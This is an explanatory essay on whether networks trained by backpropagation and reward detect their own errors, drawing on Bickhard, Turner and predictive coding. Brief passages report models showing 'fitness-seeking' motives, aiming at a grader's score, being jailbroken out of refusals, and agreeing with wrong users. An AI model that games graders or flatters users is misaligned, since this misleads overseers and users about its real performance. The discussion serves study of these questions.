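# Whether learning from an externally computed loss is error detection by the learner

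## One training step and three questions about its error

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers usually set the weights by writing a second program that feeds the network examples, measures the gap between each output and the desired output as a number called the loss, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. Engineers describe this as learning from error. Philosophers who study representation, the capacity of a state to be about something and so to be right or wrong about it, have asked whose error it is. Some hold that the network, or a larger system that includes it, has detected a mistake. Others hold that the mistake exists only for the people who chose the desired outputs, and that the network merely has its weights changed. A third possible view is that the network was wrong but had no way to find out.

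Much of this dispute depends on what counts as the learner, so this report names the parts separately. The network is the weights and the computation that turns inputs into outputs. The training harness is the separate code that supplies the examples, computes the loss and updates the weights. The network and harness together are the training system. The target is the output that the harness counts as correct for a given input.

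### A single step

A network with one weight, w, is enough to show the procedure. Its output is y = wx, where x is the input. Suppose w = 0.5, x = 2, and the target is 3.

The network does only the forward pass, computing 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the harness does the rest of the step. The harness subtracts the target from the output, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, then squares and halves the difference to get the loss, ½(−2)² = 2. Squaring makes the loss positive whether the output is too high or too low, and the half cancels in the next stage. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the same measure, summed over all the output units, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), a chapter that set out the method for networks with several layers.

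The harness then runs the backward pass, which computes how the loss would change if the weight changed. For this network the result, called the gradient, is the difference multiplied by the input: (y − target) × x = −2 × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. In a network with many layers, the calculation runs backward through the network's own weights, but here one multiplication is enough.

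Last, the harness updates the weight by subtracting the gradient multiplied by a small step size, here 0.1, so w becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Changing each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss is called gradient descent. The same input now yields 1.8, and the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.72. Each further step on this example removes 40 per cent of the remaining gap between the output and the target of 3, so the next output is 2.28 and later ones move closer to 3.

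The table shows the same step with two other targets.

| Target | Output | Loss | Gradient | Weight after the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | +4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three rows have the same forward activity, with an input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and an output of 1. Someone with a complete record of it could not tell whether the output was too low, too high or exactly right, because the output depends only on the input and the weight, and the target enters only at the comparison. The same is true of larger networks of this kind.

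The loss is 2 in both the first and last rows, although the two cases need opposite corrections. The direction of the correction comes from the sign of the difference, which the gradient preserves but squaring removes. The new weight does not record a mistake, because a network that started with a weight of 0.9 would be identical to the one that the harness moved there.

Working code divides the labor in the same way. *Optimizing Model Parameters*, an official tutorial for the widely used software library PyTorch, trains a network to sort small images of clothing into ten classes. One line runs the network on a batch of 64 images. A separate loss function takes the predictions and the correct labels and returns the loss. A third command computes the gradients, and an object called the optimizer changes the weights. Yet according to the tutorial's introduction, the model "calculates the error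 in its guess". Rumelhart and colleagues similarly wrote that "the system" produces an output and then compares it with the target. Both descriptions are accurate if "model" and "system" mean the whole training system, but not if they mean the network alone.

The layout of a program also doesn't show where the network ends. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) reprints code from nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of a language model, in which the lines that compute the loss are inside the model's own forward method. Those lines run only when the caller supplies targets. Without targets, the method returns its predictions and an empty loss. Since the predictions are the same either way, those lines belong to the training harness, wherever the programmer put them.

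### Predicting the next token

Language models learn through a version of the same step. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the example phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

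The harness scores the network's output using cross-entropy, which compares the network's probabilities for the next token with a target set of probabilities. The target assigns 1 to the token that actually comes next in the training text and 0 to all the others, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of about 4.6.

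The gradient at the network's final scores is the prediction minus the target, as the *Backpropagation* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains. For the actual next token, this is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and for each other token it is the probability the network assigned to that token. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the actual token's score and lowers the scores of the other tokens, with the largest decreases for those the network considered most likely.

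In the four-word example, the loss is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The network's activity at that position is the same in both cases, as it was for the one-weight network.

The target in this kind of training is the next piece of text, so nobody has to label it. Jurafsky and Martin write that "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". But people wrote the text, and others chose the collection and decided that predicting it was the task. Human judgment enters more directly in the two stages that usually follow. In instruction tuning, the training texts pair instructions with correct responses, and the harness applies the same loss. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses, one accepted and the other rejected, usually by a person.

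Training on text differs from the one-weight example in that each target token becomes part of the input at the next position. This happens because the harness always supplies the true preceding text, whatever the network would have guessed, a practice called teacher forcing. When the network makes a prediction, it has no access to the answer, because the architecture blocks information from later tokens. One position later it has the answer and could, in principle, compare it with what it had predicted. Whether trained networks do anything like this depends on their internal workings, and the existence of a loss in the harness does not settle the question.

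Once training ends, the harness usually goes away. Krishnamurthy describes generation as a loop with fixed weights, in which the network computes probabilities, the program draws a token from them and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. There is no true next token to compare with, so nothing computes a loss. A network in this condition is called frozen, and most deployed language models are frozen. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the consequence for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools: an agent that solves a hard request today starts from scratch when the same request comes back tomorrow.

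Some recent systems no longer clearly separate the network that acts from the harness that corrects it, though they remain unusual. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan et al., 2026) describes a language model that edited its own weights. In a commentary on the paper, Downes (2026) explains that part of the difficulty was finding which of 27 billion weights to change, and that one test gave the model a broken version of itself to repair.

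### Four meanings of "error"

Statisticians used the word "error" long before it was adopted in machine learning. Campolo (2025) argues that statisticians studied the regularity of errors to reveal a normal type, whereas machine learning uses errors to refine a desired behavior. In the debate about networks, the word refers to at least four different things, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from switching between them.

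An error can be a mismatch with a target, which is what the loss measures. This kind of error requires only two quantities and a rule for comparing them. In the worked example, the output 1 mismatches the target 3 even though the output isn't about anything.

An error can also be a falsehood, a state or statement that misrepresents the world. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A network that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 there has a loss of only about 0.11. A network that puts nearly all its probability on "Canberra" has a large loss, and the harness will adjust its weights toward the false answer. Over a large and mostly accurate body of text, the two kinds of error may coincide, but the harness measures only the mismatch between the prediction and the text.

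Error can also mean failure to reach a goal. A heating system with an accurate thermometer can fail to warm a room because somebody left a window open. None of the system's readings are false, and its output may be exactly what its designers specified for that temperature. Conversely, someone can act on a false belief and succeed by luck.

Finally, engineers use "error" for a signal that carries information about one of these conditions. Rumelhart and colleagues define an "error signal" for every unit in a network, including the hidden units between input and output, which have no targets to mismatch. Even at the output, a larger mismatch can produce a smaller signal. For the type of unit used in most of their experiments, whose output o lies between 0 and 1, the signal is (target − o) × o × (1 − o). If the target is 1, an output of 0.5 misses by 0.5 and produces a signal of 0.125, while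 an output of 0.01 misses by 0.99 and produces a signal of about 0.01. The second signal is smaller because the factor o × (1 − o), which measures how readily the unit responds to a change in its input, is close to 0 when o is close to 0.

Training sends error signals back through a network, but this alone doesn't show that the network detects its errors, though people often infer that it does. The signals are derived from a mismatch, whereas detecting an error, at least as philosophers of representation usually understand it, means detecting that something is false. The inference therefore needs one argument to get from mismatch to falsehood and another to show that the network itself does the detecting.

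### The three questions

An error is system-detectable if the system can register it and act on it without an outside observer. The term comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who argues in *Interaction and Representation* that nothing can represent the world for itself unless it can detect error in this way.

An error is observer-relative if it exists only by the standard of someone who designs, uses or watches the system. For example, a weather vane that has rusted in place is wrong about the wind by the standard of a sailor who consults it, but nothing in the vane detects the error.

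To place a learning system between these poles, we have to ask where the comparison happens. In the supervised step, the loss function, which runs in the harness, compares the network's output with the target. Some reinforcement learners, which train on rewards for their actions, instead compare their own forecast of future reward with the reward they then receive and their next forecast.

Another question is whether the system that acts uses the result. In the PyTorch tutorial, the training loop computes the loss and changes the network's weights accordingly. The test loop runs the same network and loss function on images held back from training, but it leaves the weights unchanged and prints the figures for a human reader. These show accuracy rising from 43.1 per cent after the first pass through the training data to 70.3 per cent after the tenth. Both loops make the same comparison, but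 only the training loop uses it to change what the network will do.

It is harder to say whether that effect means the network uses the loss. The network never receives the loss as an input. The harness uses the loss to change the network's weights before the network runs again. People who count the harness as part of the learner will say that the learner used the loss, while people who think the learner is just the network will say that something else used the loss to change it.

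The remaining question is who set the standard. In the worked example, somebody chose 3 as the target and the squared difference as the measure of failure. If the target had been −1, the same output would have needed the opposite correction. The answer to this question can vary independently of the answers to the other two. For example, a pupil who marks her own test with the teacher's answer key makes the comparison herself and learns from the result, but the teacher decided which answers count as right.

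The experiment that Tablan and colleagues ran on frozen networks gives another combination of answers. Their agents handled simulated bank customers over 97 tasks, with four attempts at each. After each attempt, an outside program checked whether the bank's database had ended in the required state, and the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. The agent then wrote itself a short rule, which it could look up on later attempts. For one of the two models tested, this feedback raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without such a memory, and supplying the correct sequence of actions after a failure raised it to 2.6 times. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, though they have released their data and code. As in ordinary supervised training, the comparison took place outside the agent and the test's designers set the standard. But no weights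 changed, and the network received the result as text in its input, which never happens with a loss.

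## The argument that the tutor, not the network, determines the error

In *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995), Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen argue in detail that a trained network's errors are observer-relative. They use the word "tutor" for whoever or whatever tells a learning system whether its output was right or wrong. In supervised training, the harness is the tutor, and it uses targets that people chose. Bickhard and Terveen argue that a system with a tutor learns how to satisfy the tutor, which is different from learning about the things the tutor has in mind. Their argument depends on a criterion for representation that Bickhard defended separately in *Interaction and Representation* (1999).

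### Wrong for the system

Philosophers of representation widely agree that a state can represent something only if it can be wrong. Bickhard adds that the system itself must be able to detect when it is wrong. He argues that only what can be in error for a system can be free of error for that system, and that only what can be free of error for it can represent anything for it. Because this criterion concerns representation for the system itself, the rusted weather vane may represent the wind for the sailor who consults it without representing anything for itself.

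Some of Bickhard's opponents hold that a state represents whatever regularly causes it. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when the animal sees a cow, and also when it sees a horse on a dark night. On this view, the state seems to represent "a cow or a horse on a dark night", so it is never wrong. One repair relies on the fact that horses trigger the state only because cows do, while cows would trigger it even if horses never did. According to this repair, the state therefore represents cows, and its response to the horse is a mistake. Bickhard replies that only an observer who can already tell cows from horses could check which trigger depends on which. The animal cannot, so the repair defines an error for the observer. He makes the same objection to theories that define error by a state's evolutionary history.

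He also doubts that the repair picks out errors about anything. When a signalling molecule docks on the surface of a cell, it sets off a response inside. A poison that mimics the molecule sets off the same response, but only because the cell responds to the real one. The dependence is the same as with the cow and the horse, yet the cell has no belief about what has docked. Its response may harm it, but nothing in the cell is false. Likewise, a large loss might be a mismatch without anything being false.

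The criterion bears on learning because a system can't correct an error it can't detect. Bickhard concludes, citing his book with Terveen, that what people call learning in such a system is "pre-formed or pre-designed". This is only half right about neural networks. Designers decide in advance which outputs count as correct, but they don't design the weights that produce those outputs, and in a large network they usually can't say how the weights do it.

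### The sorter and the chess program

Bickhard and Terveen start from the premise that learning requires error. A system that changed in the same way regardless of how well it performed would have no tendency to improve.

They then hold that error requires output. A system might sort its inputs into Xs and Ys and do nothing with the result. An observer who can tell Xs from Ys may find mistakes in the sorting, but the sorting has no consequences for the system, so nothing can go wrong for it. If the system produces an output, the output can have consequences, and some of these can return to the system as a sign of failure.

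In tutored learning, the designer arranges for that sign to come back. The designer builds the mechanism by which an error signal changes the system, and separately decides which outputs will trigger it. Bickhard and Terveen accept that the mechanism exists, and that a network trained by back-propagation, the backward calculation of gradients described earlier, has a built-in error condition. They object to what that error condition is about.

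They conclude that the system learns how to satisfy the tutor. A sorter with a tutor learns to produce the outputs that the tutor accepts, and this need not include learning that anything is an X. With a perfectly reliable tutor the difference is hard to see, but a careless tutor brings it out. Suppose that the tutor mislabels one X in ten as a Y, at random, and that the harness uses the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives an X a probability p of being an X, its average loss on Xs is

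−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when p is 0.9. A network that was 99 per cent sure of the truth would have an average loss of about 0.47, and gradient descent would lower its confidence toward 0.9. If the tutor's mistakes follow a pattern, such as calling every small X a Y, the network can bring its loss close to zero only by copying them.

When a program learns chess by playing against itself, nobody marks its moves, but its designer still decides what counts as an error. The program applies a test for checkmate and adjusts its play after a defeat. The designer wrote that test and decided that a defeat should make the moves leading to it less likely. If the designer reversed the sign of the adjustment, the same program would learn to get itself checkmated. Bickhard and Terveen therefore call an internal criterion and an external tutor minor variants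 of each other.

The chess program makes the comparison internally and uses the result, while a network in supervised training does neither. Bickhard and Terveen treat these differences as minor because a designer still set the standard, so redrawing the learner's boundary to include the loss function wouldn't satisfy them.

### An outcome that the system had indicated

Bickhard and Terveen propose that a system is in error, for itself, when it doesn't reach an internal outcome that it had indicated. This criterion replaces both the tutor and the built-in criterion. In his 1999 article, Bickhard explains how this could work without assuming the representation that the account is supposed to explain.

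An animal usually has several things it could do. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue and eat, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it may do better to jump into the water. It therefore needs some way to mark which interactions are available, without starting them, and where each would lead. If these marks represented outcomes in the outside world, the account would be circular. Bickhard avoids this by making the outcomes internal states of the system. He compares the marks to pointers in a computer program, which are stored addresses that can pick out a procedure or a state without describing it.

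Suppose something small and dark moves in front of the frog. The frog's nervous system marks tongue-flicking as available and links it to an internal state that normally follows eating. The frog flicks its tongue and catches a pebble, so it doesn't enter that state. This failure occurs inside the frog, and its later processing can depend on it. The frog doesn't have to compare a picture of a fly with a picture of a pebble, or know anything about how its ancestors fed.

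This also gives the frog's state something to be wrong about. The linked state will follow only if the surroundings have the right properties, for example if the moving thing is edible. The frog doesn't represent these properties explicitly, but its marking presupposes them. If the linked state doesn't follow, at least one presupposition was false, though the failure alone doesn't show which. Bickhard suggests that more familiar kinds of representation grow out of webs of such markings. A child can look at, handle, throw or chew a toy block, and each of these possibilities indicates that the others are available.

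The one-weight network from the earlier example fails this test even without the argument about designers. It multiplies its input by its weight and represents no further state as the expected result, so no later event inside it could count as the expected result failing to occur.

### A young face with painted wrinkles

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) apply Bickhard's criterion to modern networks. They begin with a row of falling dominoes, in which the first tile knocks over the second and the second knocks over the third. Saying that the second tile represents the first tile's fall to the third would explain nothing, because the second tile's fall already accounts for the third's. A representation must be able to occur when the thing it represents is absent, which is also why it can be mistaken, as when someone takes a rope for a snake. They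 argue that the person's state is supposed to indicate snakes, not ropes, because the person could later discover the mistake.

They find nothing comparable in a feedforward network, in which activity runs once from input to output. Other researchers had reported that a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, had learned to represent the age and gender of faces. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya answer that a network could appear to detect age by responding to visible signs such as wrinkles and longer ear lobes. If somebody paints wrinkles on a young face and the network classifies it as "old", the network has correctly indicated wrinkles and "did not make any mistake from its own perspective".

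Adding probabilities doesn't change their verdict. In a toy world where an agent can only look at a red ball or a green ball, the agent could use Bayes's rule to infer which ball it is looking at. But "ball A" would be little more than a label for redness, with no hidden properties that could turn out to be missing.

The painted face example shows that nothing in the network's single pass could reveal the paint. The further claim, that the network's state means "wrinkled" and was therefore correct, needs the premise that a state can only mean something the system could detect an error about. Someone who rejects that premise can say that the state means "old", that it was false, and that the network had no way to discover this. The example also doesn't depend on a tutor who labels faces. An autoencoder's target is its own input, so it needs no age labels, and it still can't detect the paint.

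Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya instead propose a small circuit that recognises salt and sugar. They treat a concept as a set of patterns whose elements should occur together or not at all. For salt, "tasting" goes with "salty", and "looking" goes with "white". Once half of a pattern's elements are present, the pattern applies and the other half should be present too.

The circuit can infer salt from white grains alone, and this inference predicts a salty taste if tasting occurs. If the "tasting" unit then becomes active while the "salty" unit stays inactive, an error unit that marks a missing element switches on. A second kind of error unit marks an element that is active when it shouldn't be. When tasting and saltiness are both present, or both absent, excitation and inhibition cancel out and the error units stay inactive. The combined activity of the error units inhibits the "salt" unit,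 which normally keeps itself active through a connection back to itself and competes with the "sugar" unit to explain the input.

The circuit therefore makes the comparison itself as it runs, and the result can overturn its current conclusion. The two researchers simulated this process. They also suggest that error units could guide attention and learning, or drive behaviour. For someone curing meat, a unit signalling that salt is missing could prompt them to fetch some.

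Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's circuit poses a problem for Bickhard and Terveen. Its designers decided which patterns define salt, just as the designer of a harness decides which outputs count as correct. If choosing the standard were enough to make an error the designer's rather than the system's, this circuit wouldn't detect errors either, although they built it as an example of a system that does.

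### Norms from outside the model

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) asks whether language models are agents, and focuses more on where a system's norms come from than on where it makes comparisons. On the account the paper adopts, an agent produces or at least sustains itself, follows norms that arise from the need to do so, and is the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets these conditions. Its own metabolism makes sugar good for it and certain poisons bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. In people, habits and a sense of identity can also generate norms. For example, a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is trying to meet a standard that is part of who that philosopher is.

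They argue that a language model has nothing like this. It won't fall apart if it performs badly, and the loss function that shaped it is "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". ChatGPT's behaviour, they say, shows this lack of internal norms, because it can't recognise failure on its own and often repeats itself unproductively. They acknowledge that models can often identify earlier mistakes when asked, but say that models never "realize" a mistake without being prompted.

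The point about the loss function is correct for a network as defined here, since the loss appears nowhere in its forward pass. The claim about recognising failure is a separate, empirical one, and material in the same paper gives reason to doubt it. Barandiaran and Almendros report that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model might write a step, then write that the step was mistaken and replace it, although no user asked for a check. If training is said to have supplied the prompt, then "prompted" no longer means that somebody asked, and the claim only amounts to repeating that the model's habits came from training.

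Their standard for agency also requires more than Bickhard's standard for error. His account of indicated outcomes doesn't require that a system be in danger of falling apart. A robot with a secure power supply and spare parts could still fail to reach a state it had marked as the result of an action. Barandiaran and Almendros may be right that such a robot isn't an autonomous agent, but it wouldn't follow that the robot can't detect its errors. They also accept that if the mind is defined by how it processes information, as a rival theory holds, it is hard to deny that language models are agents.

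### A reward that the network never receives

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates part of an argument by the AI researcher Alex Turner, who holds that reward is not in general what a trained system aims at. The essay describes the usual procedure in reinforcement learning. The network acts through a number of episodes, a reward function then scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the weights so that well-scored actions become more likely. The network never receives the score, although the word "reward" suggests that it does. If the network were conscious, the essay suggests, it would repeatedly wake in some environment with no memories, act for a while, and fall unconscious again, with slightly altered tendencies each time.

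The essay compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs, where a more common comparison is giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. Someone tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do, and kills the others. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none of them ever had a biscuit. The comparison isn't exact, because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights in a calculated direction and doesn't have to wait for a useful variant to arise by chance. But it does show how a standard can shape a creature's behaviour without the creature ever noticing the standard.

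This is true of common training methods, but engineers could train models differently. One reader commented below the essay that a program could give the model its reward, although ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't. The bank-service agents in the earlier example did receive their results as text. The essay also leaves out agents that predict their own future reward.

An experiment described in the essay complicates the claim that a system learns how to satisfy its tutor. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Reaching the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The agent had learned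 something that satisfied its tutor during training, but it had not acquired the tutor's standard, so it could not use that standard to notice its failure once the coin moved.

Other evidence suggests that some networks may acquire a version of the standard. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports various signs of "fitness-seeking" motivations in models. A model with such a motivation might aim for a high score from a grader. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing before reinforcement learning, so they can already have information about graders and scores when it starts. A network that could predict a grader's response might check a planned answer against that prediction before giving it. The real reward would still go only to the harness, but a network that never sees its reward could contain a substitute for it.

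### Whether a trained model maximises its objective

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion from how language models learn. Sarma argues that no system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses determine the reward, can respond to norms at all. On this view, an agent must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and have an alarm that suspends what it is doing when it is about to cross one. In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating, but the pilot stops because carrying on with contradictory readings is impermissible, whatever the expected benefit.

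Such an alarm would be a form of system-detectable error, and Sarma gives two reasons why a trained model can't have one. The first is that training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single number, so the system will give up 100 points of accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. The second is that no part of the trained system is independent of the maximisation, because every change of state in it is "exhaustively determined by maximizing an objective function".

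The second reason fails because nothing in a network's forward pass searches for the output with the lowest loss. After one training step, the one-weight network produced 1.8 for a target of 3, and it will produce 1.8 for that input every time until its weight changes. A system that met its objective whenever it ran would produce 3. The objective helped to determine the network's weight, which in turn determines the output.

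Language models also usually answer users without the reward model, a second network that scores responses during training. The scores available at that stage are the network's own probabilities, and programs often don't choose the highest. This differs from Sarma's description, in which the trained system always produces the highest-scoring sequence, apart from occasional departures by chance. In the earlier four-word example, a program that drew words according to their probabilities would pick something other than "all", the most probable word, 56 per cent of the time.

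Choosing the most probable token at every step doesn't guarantee the most probable sequence. Suppose a text can begin with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. A program that always takes the top token begins with A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, but the best sequence beginning with B has probability 0.36.

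Sarma could reply that a network maximises whatever score its weights define. The premise would then be true, but only trivially, because any predictable device maximises a score that awards one point for what the device does and none for anything else. A thermostat does so, and so would a pilot whose behaviour followed fixed laws. Read this way, the premise cannot show whether a device contains an alarm.

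*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, draws the distinction that Sarma's argument depends on, between the process that shaped an agent and the agent's own choice of actions. When an agent's training has a cut-off, only the choice of actions continues after deployment, whereas in people, who keep learning, both go on at once. The CoinRun agent's behaviour shows the separation, since an agent that maximised its training objective whenever it ran would have gone to the coin.

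Sarma draws a similar distinction about humans. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, but according to Sarma it produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", creatures whose mechanisms follow their own internal logic. Similarly, gradient descent favours a high reward, but it may produce networks whose mechanisms don't use the reward when they operate. Sarma points out that gradient descent has to reduce all values to one number. But natural selection does something similar, since every trait counts through its effect on reproduction, and by Sarma's own account people still acquired alarms.

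Current language models may still lack anything that deserves to be called an alarm. Sarma notes that some prompts easily get models to abandon their refusals, and that models tend to agree with users who are wrong. These failures show that trained boundaries often give way under pressure. But they are evidence about particular networks, and don't show that training by reward makes an alarm impossible.

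### Deciding what counts as an error, and detecting it

The weakest step in Bickhard and Terveen's argument is the move from "the designer decided what counts as an error" to "the system doesn't detect it". A pupil who marks her own test with the teacher's answer key detects errors by a standard she didn't set, so she is a counterexample.

A defender of the argument can reply that the pupil could already read, act and represent the world before the lessons began, while a network starts with random weights. That is a fair reply, and the example of the pupil doesn't prove that networks detect anything. But the reply relies on what the pupil can do, and no longer on who chose the standard.

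Bickhard's positive account has the same implication. On this account, a system is in error when it doesn't enter a state that it had marked as the outcome of an interaction. The account sets no condition on who arranged for the system to mark that state, and Bickhard postpones how such markings arise as a separate question. An engineer could wire a robot's markings by hand, and the robot's failures would then meet every condition in the account. Bickhard could require that no outsider install the markings, but he would then have to explain why natural selection may install an animal's.

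Systems can also combine the origin of the standard with the place of the comparison in different ways.

| System | Who or what settles the correct answer | Where the comparison happens | What the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter with a tutor | The tutor | Outside the network | The network's weights |
| Chess program playing itself | The designer's rules for winning | Inside the program | The program's later play |
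| Salt circuit | The patterns its designers chose | Inside the circuit | The circuit's current conclusion |
| Network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature | The weather | In the training harness | The network's weights |

The temperature forecaster is the reverse of the salt circuit. People choose to predict temperature and decide how to score the forecasts, although they don't decide how warm tomorrow will be. This makes the target more objective than a tutor's label, but the network is no closer to detecting its mistakes, because the harness still compares the forecasts with the actual temperatures. The conclusion that the network doesn't detect the error in ordinary supervised training is well supported because the comparison happens outside the network. Bickhard and Terveen dismissed the importance of where the comparison happens when they called an internal criterion and an external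 tutor minor variants.

Read more charitably, they grant that a back-propagation network has an error condition but may mean that it registers the wrong thing. The sorter receives only the tutor's rejection of an output. If the tutor calls an X a Y, the sorter cannot tell this false verdict from a true one, and training will move it away from the truth.

On this reading, what matters is whether anything besides the tutor's verdict could count against the system's state. A child who hears a parent call a fox a dog may later notice that the animal doesn't behave like any dog she knows. If someone labels a bowl of sugar "salt", a taste of it will still activate the salt circuit's error units. Other people taught the child the word, and designers gave the circuit its patterns, but both have further expectations that can fail whatever the tutor says. The sorter has no such expectations. A language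 model might have many, because it meets the same words in millions of different contexts, so the sorter's case can't settle the language model's.

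## The reply that the learner includes the procedure that trains it

The conclusion that a supervised network doesn't detect its errors depends on counting only the network as the learner. The learner could instead be the whole training system, which compares the network's output with the target at every step and uses the result to adjust the network.

In learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, a learner is a training procedure A that takes a set of examples S and returns a function h = A(S), called a hypothesis. The hypothesis makes the predictions and has a fixed error rate, so further examples can improve the predictions only by leading A to return a different hypothesis. In this sense, a trained network is something a learner has produced. Some programmers use the word the same way. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes sample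 code in which a component named "Learner" holds a model, a loss and an optimizer, with one method for training and another for predicting.

Biology supports this reply better than terminology does. Animals learn largely through synaptic plasticity, changes in the strength of the connections between nerve cells. A rat can see a light without any of its synapses changing, so plasticity isn't part of that act of seeing. We still say that the rat learns, not just its chemistry. By the same reasoning, gradient descent could be part of the learner even though it isn't part of the forward pass.

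Counting the training procedure as part of the learner also weakens the argument about tutors, at least for language models, whose targets nobody has to label. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the next token as "generated by nature". People wrote the text, but they weren't grading a network. A training system that assigns a low probability to the next word and then reads that word is in much the same position as the temperature forecaster, who learns from the weather whether a forecast was right.

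The comparison with the rat, the most important part of this case, assumes that the harness is as much a part of the network as plasticity is of a nervous system. The backward pass gives some support to that assumption.

### How a hidden unit gets its error signal

A hidden unit has no target, so no one can subtract its output from the right answer. Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to compute an error signal for it from the signals of the units it feeds:

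δ_j = f′(net_j) × Σ_k δ_k w_kj

Here δ_j is the error signal of hidden unit j, δ_k is the error signal of unit k in the next layer, and w_kj is the strength of the connection from j to k. The total input to unit j is net_j, and f′ is the same responsiveness factor that appears in the signal for an output unit. A positive signal means that increasing the unit's activity would lower the loss.

Suppose a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1. The output units have error signals of 0.10 and −0.04, so the weighted sum is 0.10 × 2 + (−0.04) × (−1) = 0.24. For the type of unit that Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used, f′ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the hidden unit's signal is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. If the second weight were 6, the same error signals would give a sum of −0.04 and a hidden unit signal of −0.01. The hidden unit's activity would then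 have to decrease, rather than increase, to reduce the error.

Each unit's share of the error therefore depends on the network's own weights and activations. The harness has no separate list of what every hidden unit should have done, and nobody could write one for a large network. This counts in favour of the wider boundary, because the procedure that corrects the network needs the network's internal details.

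But the equation only distributes an error that is already there. If the signals at the output are all zero, every hidden signal is zero too, whatever the weights. The harness, which is outside the network, produces the output signals by comparing the network's output with the target.

Part of a network can also carry an error signal without learning from it. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a programmer can hold any number of the weights constant, and the error signals will still pass back through them. A frozen middle layer could therefore transmit every error signal to the layers below without ever changing.

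### Networks that carry the error in their own activity

In standard training, the backward pass is a separate calculation that uses the weights in reverse. Nerve fibres mostly carry signals in one direction, one reason many neuroscientists have doubted that brains could use back-propagation. Researchers trying to explain how a brain might do something equivalent have designed networks in which the error is part of the network's activity.

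Predictive coding is the best-known proposal. Some units carry predictions about the activity of other units, and separate error units carry the difference between predicted and actual activity. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) compares the strategy to video compression, which suppresses the predictable parts of a picture so that only the residual errors drive further processing. The salt circuit described earlier has similar error units.

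A chain of three units shows how such a network can learn from a target. The input is 2, the target is 3, the weight from input to hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight from hidden unit to output is 1. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 1. Back-propagation then computes an output signal of 3 − 1 = 2 and a hidden signal of 2 × 1 = 2.

A predictive coding network instead holds the output unit at 3 and lets the hidden unit settle where the sum of the squared errors is lowest. The input predicts a hidden activity of 1, while an output of 3 would need a hidden activity of 3. The hidden unit settles at 2, and both error units then have a value of 1.

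Both methods change a weight in proportion to the activity before it multiplied by the error after it. Both increase the two weights, but back-propagation does so in the ratio 2 × 2 to 1 × 2, or 2 to 1, and the predictive coding network in the ratio 2 × 1 to 2 × 1, or 1 to 1.

The weight changes match those of back-propagation exactly if the network's predictions stay at their forward-pass values while the error units settle. The output error then stays at 2, and the hidden error settles at the output error multiplied by the connecting weight, as in the equation for a hidden unit. The match is approximate if the target has only a small influence on the activity. If the squared output error counts for a hundredth as much as usual, the hidden unit moves only from 1 to about 1.02, and the ratio of the weight changes is about 1.96 to 1. So a network can come close to back-propagation using errors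 that its own units carry, but only under one of these two conditions.

The comparison happens inside the network, so the wider boundary isn't needed to make it internal. But in this example, somebody still has to supply the target, 3. When the trained network runs without a target, its output unit takes the value that the hidden unit predicts, and both errors fall to zero even if the answer is wrong. A predictive coding network that predicts its own sensory input can still compare its predictions with that input after training, because the input keeps arriving.

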